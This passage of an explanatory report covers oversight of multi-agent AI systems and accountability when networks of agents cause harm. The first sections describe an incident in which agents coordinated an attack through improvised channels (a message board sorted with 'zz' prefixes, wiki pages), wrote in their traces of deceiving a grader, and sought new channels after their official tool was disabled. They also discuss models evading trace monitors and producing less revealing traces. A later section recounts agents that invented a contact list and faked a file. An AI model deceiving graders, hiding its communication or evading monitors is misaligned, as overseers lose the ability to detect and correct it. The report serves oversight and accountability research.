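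Agents' shared habits can also help overseers find their messages. Agents began their messages with "zz" because the tool they used to read the board listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put those messages at the top. OpenAI later found nearly 1,200 of the relevant transcripts by searching for the board's location followed by those two letters. On the wiki, agents used "ZZZ" to put a page at the end of the moderator's list. The letters are easy to find, but their purpose is clear only to someone who knows how each site sorts its pages.

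### Signals that are not language

"Neuralese" is a nickname for messages made of a model's internal numbers instead of words. A glossary can't make these messages readable, and text sent alongside them may omit information, as the picture captions did in Alabdulkareem and colleagues' test.

The agents in July communicated in text and files. An agent that works through ordinary tools normally has no access to the numbers inside its own model, so it can't start sending neuralese by itself the way it can start writing on a wiki. A developer has to build that channel. This makes neuralese the easiest of these problems to prevent, at least for now, but developers have a reason to want it because it saves tokens and time.

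Pandey mainly intends such channels to stay inside one operator's cluster, and OpenAI's agents were also all inside one company. This limits who receives the messages, but the operator's own staff may still be unable to read them.

### Whether sharing traces helps overseers

The July incident is good evidence for keeping reasoning in plain language. The messages show what agents told each other, but investigators needed the reasoning traces to find out why so many joined the attack. In the traces, agents wrote openly that they were breaking the rules of their task and described how they meant to deceive the grader. OpenAI also used traces to review the training of the model behind most of the attack. It found that the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents had stayed about the same during training, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't, had risen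 sharply.

If agents routinely shared their traces, overseers could look for the same plan in several agents' traces and see which agent had first questioned it. A second agent might also notice a problem before any person did, as some agents in DeepMind's mathematics experiment noticed the cheating.

However, the July traces may have been frank because the agents didn't expect anyone who mattered to read them. The agents worked hard to disguise their recorded actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but they offer one possible explanation, which is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning traces, so the models have had little reason to write them for an audience. Traces shared with other companies' agents would have an audience, so overseers might get more text to inspect but less reliable information from it.

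Models may already change what they write when they are told about a reader. In tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, telling the model about a monitor could make it write a disproportionately short trace, according to OpenAI's documentation as quoted by Gizmodo. OpenAI also reports that the model's traces reveal substantially less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

OpenAI's safety overview for Astra is more reassuring in some ways. Models of this class could evade OpenAI's trace monitors, but mainly in tests where they were told to try. OpenAI saw no evidence of steganography (hiding a message inside text that looks ordinary) and thinks evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of failures in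 tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

A model that misbehaves less often can still have more undetected misbehaviour if its traces reveal less. Suppose one model misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 runs and a monitor catches 90% of these cases, so it misses one. A newer model misbehaves in only four, but with less revealing traces the monitor catches half of them, so it misses two. OpenAI hasn't shown that this has happened with Astra, but a lower rate of misbehaviour alone doesn't rule it out.

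Training could make this worse. OpenAI is extending its trace monitoring to training runs and adding training rewards that discourage unsafe behaviour. If a model loses reward whenever a monitor catches it sending an unauthorised message, it may learn to stop sending such messages, or to send them in a form the monitor misses. A monitor that alerts staff without affecting the model's reward puts much less pressure on the model to hide things. Some pressure remains, because developers will presumably change their training in response to what they find.

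### What keeps communication readable

Developers can do several things to keep agents' communication readable, and each has a cost.

| Design choice | What overseers gain | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Text instead of internal states | Messages that people and ordinary software can check | More tokens and time |
| Named fields and defined terms | Words that keep one meaning | Agents struggle to report what the designer didn't foresee |
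| One official, logged channel | A known place to look | Upkeep, and agents may still improvise others |
| No training on traces | More candid reasoning | A way to correct bad reasoning |
| A private trace and a separate message to peers | A trace with a smaller audience | Peers learn less about the sender's reasons |

The last choice seems the best answer to the problem of candour, because overseers would keep the most informative record. It also helps to protect private information, but it conflicts with the more ambitious proposals for shared reasoning.

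An official channel may make agents less likely to improvise their own, as Clark suggests. But OpenAI's models looked for other channels when their official tool was switched off, and OpenAI believes they learned to do this from being trained to work together through that tool. A developer who provides a channel should therefore also train and test agents in settings where they are supposed to work alone.

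Good records matter as much as readable messages. The July transcripts didn't show when each action happened, so the investigators had to estimate the times. Agents also confused each other's identities. Some began signing their messages cryptographically on 13 July, after one accidentally impersonated another. An operator could automatically record the time and sender of every message in a log that agents can't edit. This would be cheap compared with the agents, but the log would contain a lot of private data that the operator would have to protect.

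Staff also have to act on what the monitors find. OpenAI now aims to notify them within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. This rule would probably have stopped the test in June, but false alarms could also halt useful work. If OpenAI ran 10,000 agents a day and the monitor raised a serious false alarm about one in every 1,000, staff would have ten false alarms a day to investigate and would be under constant pressure to dismiss alerts quickly. In June, staff investigated the alert about the message board and still decided not to act on it.

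## Who is accountable when a network of agents causes harm?

Suppose a small coffee roaster, a coffee exporter and a freight company each run an agent. On Monday, the freight company's agent reads on an outdated news page that dockworkers will begin an indefinite strike on Friday and close the port. The union had called off the strike on Sunday. The freight agent passes the news to the exporter's agent, which raises its price and warns the roaster's agent. When the roaster's agent asks the freight agent about the strike, the freight agent confirms it. The roaster's agent has now heard the same thing from two companies, so on Thursday it orders six months' worth of coffee.

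The roaster normally buys 20 tonnes a month at $6,000 a tonne. Its agent buys 120 tonnes at $10,000 a tonne and pays an extra $100,000 for rush shipping. The port stays open and the price returns to $6,000, so the roaster has overpaid by

120 × $4,000 + $100,000 = $580,000,

which is enough to ruin it.

| Firm | What it could have known | How it could have stopped the order | Effect on the firm |
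|---|---|---|---|
| Freight company | The strike was off, according to the union's own site | Check before passing on the news, or send a correction | Earns $100,000 extra |
| Exporter | The order was six times the usual size | Ask a person at the roaster to confirm it | Earns $480,000 extra |
| Roaster | Both warnings came from one news page | Require a person to approve large orders | Loses $580,000 |

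Any of the three could have prevented the loss, but two of them earned more because none did. The freight company could most easily have discovered that the claim was false, and the roaster could most easily have stopped the order.

### What an investigator would need

An investigator first has to establish whose agents were involved. Reid and colleagues describe three situations in which an investigator could identify the agent at fault but not anyone answerable for it: the agent uses a login that several people share, it serves several people without recording whose task it was doing, or the company's records don't link it to an owner. Existing technology can fix all three problems, so a firm has little excuse for not fixing them.

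Accountability also depends on what each agent had permission to do. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then realises partway through a negotiation that it meant $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above the new limit. The roaster's agent could easily make the same mistake. A useful record of delegated authority would therefore show who granted the permission, its purpose, spending limit and expiry date, and every later change. The agent should check this record again just before it commits money. If it hands part of the job to another agent, it should pass on only the permissions that part requires.

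The investigator also needs to know where the strike claim came from. If each message had carried the address and date of the news page, the roaster's agent could have seen that its two warnings had the same source. Without that information, a false claim can look well supported. Reid and colleagues report that an agent in the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several developers, invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a plausible name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for it for four days while people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

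Finally, the three firms' logs have to agree on the order of events. If the exporter's clock runs two minutes slow, its agent may appear to have announced the strike before the freight agent did. Synchronised clocks help. So does giving every message an identifier that any reply or repetition has to cite, which shows the order of events even when the clocks disagree. Reid and colleagues suggest that each firm sign its own part of a shared, tamper-evident log, which would stop any firm from producing a different version after the loss.

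They also recommend logging what each agent inferred from a message, along with the message. In the coffee case, this might show that the roaster's agent counted the two warnings as independent. That would be the most useful entry in the log if it accurately described what drove the decision.

### Why a complete log may not identify a cause

Under a common legal test, an action caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose the roaster's agent would have placed the order only after hearing from both companies. Removing either message would then have prevented the loss, so both companies caused it. If either message alone would have been enough, removing one would have changed nothing, so by this test neither company caused the loss. The log is identical in both cases because it records what the agent received and did, not what it would have done with only one message.

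Courts have ways of dealing with two causes that were each sufficient, but they still need to know whether that is what happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that the way to find out is to rerun the agent. An investigator would restore the roaster's agent to its state just before the order, change only the history it sees, and let it continue. If it placed the order in 90 of 100 runs with both messages, 85 with either message alone and 5 with neither, then either message alone was enough.

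The investigator could also keep the wording the same and change the apparent sender. An experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite placed the same wrong claim either in a model's own reasoning or in an outside source, such as a user or a tool. Changing the placement changed how often the model corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. The exporter's name on the warning may therefore have mattered as much as what the warning said.

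Restoring an agent's saved state may not reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then compared restored copies with the original run. The copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and including it removed every difference. An investigator who compared only the copies would have missed the problem. The test used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the final score never changed, so it doesn't show how often a flawed restoration would lead to the wrong verdict.

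For the coffee order, three firms would have to preserve their agents' states, and the exporter might have replaced its model before anyone complained. A provider's hosted model may also give different answers to the same input. In that case, the investigator would have to compare many runs of each version and could only estimate the probability that a message caused the order.

### How often software finds the fault

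Researchers have tried to automate the simpler task of reading a log and naming the agent and step at fault. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems to build Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, added 220 failures with much fuller records, including everything each agent had received. Most recently, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, trained a small model for the task and compared it with larger ones.

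| Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Su and colleagues on the same 220 failures, best score for each | 70.8% | 38.4% |

The two scores in the last row belong to different systems. The system that was best at naming the agent found the right step only 28.9% of the time. Su and colleagues didn't test the strongest closed models, which may do better. Size alone doesn't seem to be enough, since medium and large models in *FALAT* (2026) gave inconsistent results across different kinds of logs.

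The steps are much easier to find when researchers insert the errors themselves. On Who&When Pro, a benchmark built by inserting one error into each run, the best model that Su and colleagues tested found the step 72.4% of the time. Natural failures may have several contributing errors, or an error that matters only because of what another agent did later. Even low scores can overstate how well a program finds errors, because labelled errors tend to occur in particular places in the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore measures how much a program improves on guessing from position alone.

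The experts who write the answer keys also disagree. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who labelled 289 logs differed over the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts that it starts by writing code. The paper argues that several answers can be right, and that models do much better when a test allows for this. That is a fair defence of the models, but it is less reassuring for the roaster, because a court has to decide who pays even when experts reasonably disagree.

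Much of the disagreement is about what "fault" means, and greater accuracy won't settle which definition is fairer. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they blame that agent instead of the one that made the mistake. Under this rule, the roaster's agent is at fault if its job included checking claims before large purchases, whereas a rule that blames the first error would put the freight agent at fault.

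These programs also read a single set of records. In the coffee case, an investigator might get full records from the roaster but only messages from the other two firms. That is closer to the outputs-only test, in which the program found the right step about one time in six. Such a tool could suggest where a person should look first, but it is far too unreliable to decide who owes $580,000.

### One firm's agents or several

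The Australian government published the study by Reid and colleagues on 10 August 2026. According to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*, it is the first publication of Australia's AI Safety Institute. The study's main idea is that the available controls depend on how much governance the agents share.

| | One organisation | Several organisations with shared rules | No shared rules |
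|---|---|---|---|
| Why trust another agent? | The organisation governs it | The agreement binds its owner | No reason by default |
| Main controls | Full logs, a named owner for each agent, shutdown that reaches sub-agents | Shared definitions, signed logs, joint testing, delays before deals become final, dispute rules | Limits on tools and spending, treating every outsider as untrusted, voluntary identity schemes |
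| Open problems | Testing whole systems, keeping reasoning readable, sharing data on incidents | Incompatible vendor standards, places to test several firms' agents together | A trusted issuer of identities, reputations that resist fake accounts, stopping a failure across platforms |

The coffee firms belong in the middle column if they have a trading agreement that covers their agents, and in the last column if they don't. A firm can also end up in a column it didn't plan for without noticing. For example, it might build a service agent for human customers, and a customer might send an agent instead.

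Reid and colleagues give an example for firms in the middle column. A buyer's agent orders coffee, with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026, meaning 18 bags on 7 March. The supplier's agent reads the same record as 18 crates on 3 July. Shared definitions would prevent this, and so would requiring both agents to restate the terms before the deal becomes binding.

Neither control would have protected the roaster. All three agents agreed on the quantity, the price and the date, but they were wrong about the port. Simpler controls would have helped: a person's approval for large orders, a check against an outside source, and a delay before the deal becomes final. With a three-day delay, Thursday's order could still have been cancelled on Saturday, when ships were plainly leaving the port.

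The study's most useful suggestion for this case is to decide in advance who is answerable. A firm can assign responsibility to a role, such as the owner of the purchasing system, so that someone has to answer for the outcome even if investigators never find a decisive step. Reid and colleagues offer their controls as options without ranking them or estimating how much each would reduce losses, and they leave legal doctrine to lawyers and legislators.

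### What the law requires

In the United States, the roaster probably has a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not a legal agent. The program can't owe duties or pay damages, so responsibility stays with the firms. California has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

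The roaster's best hope is probably to undo the contract. Courts can sometimes do this when both sides were mistaken about a basic fact, such as whether a strike was still planned, unless the losing side bore the risk of the mistake. They can also do it when one side reasonably relied on an important false statement by the other, even an innocent one. The roaster might separately sue the freight company for carelessly supplying false business information. The Electronic Transactions Act also has a rule on errors, but it covers records that change or go wrong in transmission, and the agents transmitted the strike claim accurately.

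Shared reasoning makes these claims harder to judge. If the exporter's agent writes "the port will close on Friday" in an offer, the exporter has made a statement. But if the same words appear in a shared reasoning trace, two lines above "I should check this", it isn't clear that the exporter has stated anything, or that the roaster's agent could reasonably rely on it. Firms that exchange traces could avoid this argument by agreeing which parts of a message they vouch for.

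It is also unclear what an agent "knew". Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and intended, which made sense for programs that followed fixed rules. That approach is harder to apply to the exporter's agent, because nobody who set it up had any view about a strike.

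The EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't cover the roaster's lost money, because only people can claim under it, not companies, and only for injury and certain damage to property or data. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. If the three agents had shared false information about an allergen and a customer had fallen ill, the customer might have a claim.

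The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires logs and human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. It doesn't class ordinary purchasing as high-risk, and it doesn't set out who compensates whom for harm. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

Official guidance fills some of the gap, though firms can ignore it. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, make particular people accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. Reid and colleagues list it as guidance for single agents. It would have encouraged the roaster to require human approval for large orders, but it is less helpful for deciding what the roaster may believe when two other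 firms' agents agree. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, which includes work on identifying and authorising agents. Good standards of this kind would show that all three coffee agents were genuine and had permission to act, but neither point is in dispute.

### Who should bear the loss

Making operators liable is the most sensible starting point, because the operator decides what its agent may spend, which sources it uses and when a person has to approve its actions. But if that only means each firm absorbs its own losses, the freight company has no reason to check its strike reports, even when a check would save its customers far more than it costs. If one report in 1,000 is false and each false one costs a customer $580,000, a check that always caught the error would save customers an average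 of $580 per report and would probably cost a few cents.

A contract can fix this by making each firm responsible for the claims it introduces. The freight company could guarantee that it had confirmed any port closure with an official source that day, and accept a fixed share of the loss if it hadn't. This is easier to enforce than a general duty to reason well, because the log would record whether the check took place. Small firms may lack the bargaining power to get such a clause, which is an argument for putting it in a marketplace's standard terms.

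Developer liability makes sense for a narrower set of cases. If a model regularly treats old news pages as current, its developer is the only party likely to see the pattern across thousands of customers, and can correct it for all of them. But the developer doesn't know that a roaster has let its agent spend $1.3 million without approval. Holding the developer liable for every bad purchase would make it pay for decisions it had no part in. It could reasonably be held liable when the same fault appears across many operators' agents under ordinary settings.

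Insurance could keep the roaster in business while the others argue, but shared models and shared information make the risk unusually hard to insure. If 1,000 insured firms each have a 1% chance of a $580,000 loss in a year, and the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims, or $5.8 million, and the total won't vary enormously. If every firm's agent would act on the same false report, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then $580 million at once. The long-run average is the same, but a small insurer would not survive the bad year.

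Insurers also lack data, since companies rarely publish failures they catch internally. Some are avoiding the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers that offer cover can demand better records in return. According to Reid and colleagues, AIUC-1, an agent standard from a company that also arranges insurance for agents, requires logging the full chain of actions.

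Open networks badly need shared registries that would link each agent to a firm that can be sued. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers could connect more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. Reid and colleagues compare the missing registry to Let's Encrypt, the free service that gave most websites a verifiable identity, and note that nobody has the funding or standing to build an equivalent for agents. A registry would also have to withdraw an agent's identity quickly if the agent is compromised, which is difficult when other firms keep using old copies of the records. The coffee firms already know each other, so they need a registry much less than they need a clause about false claims.
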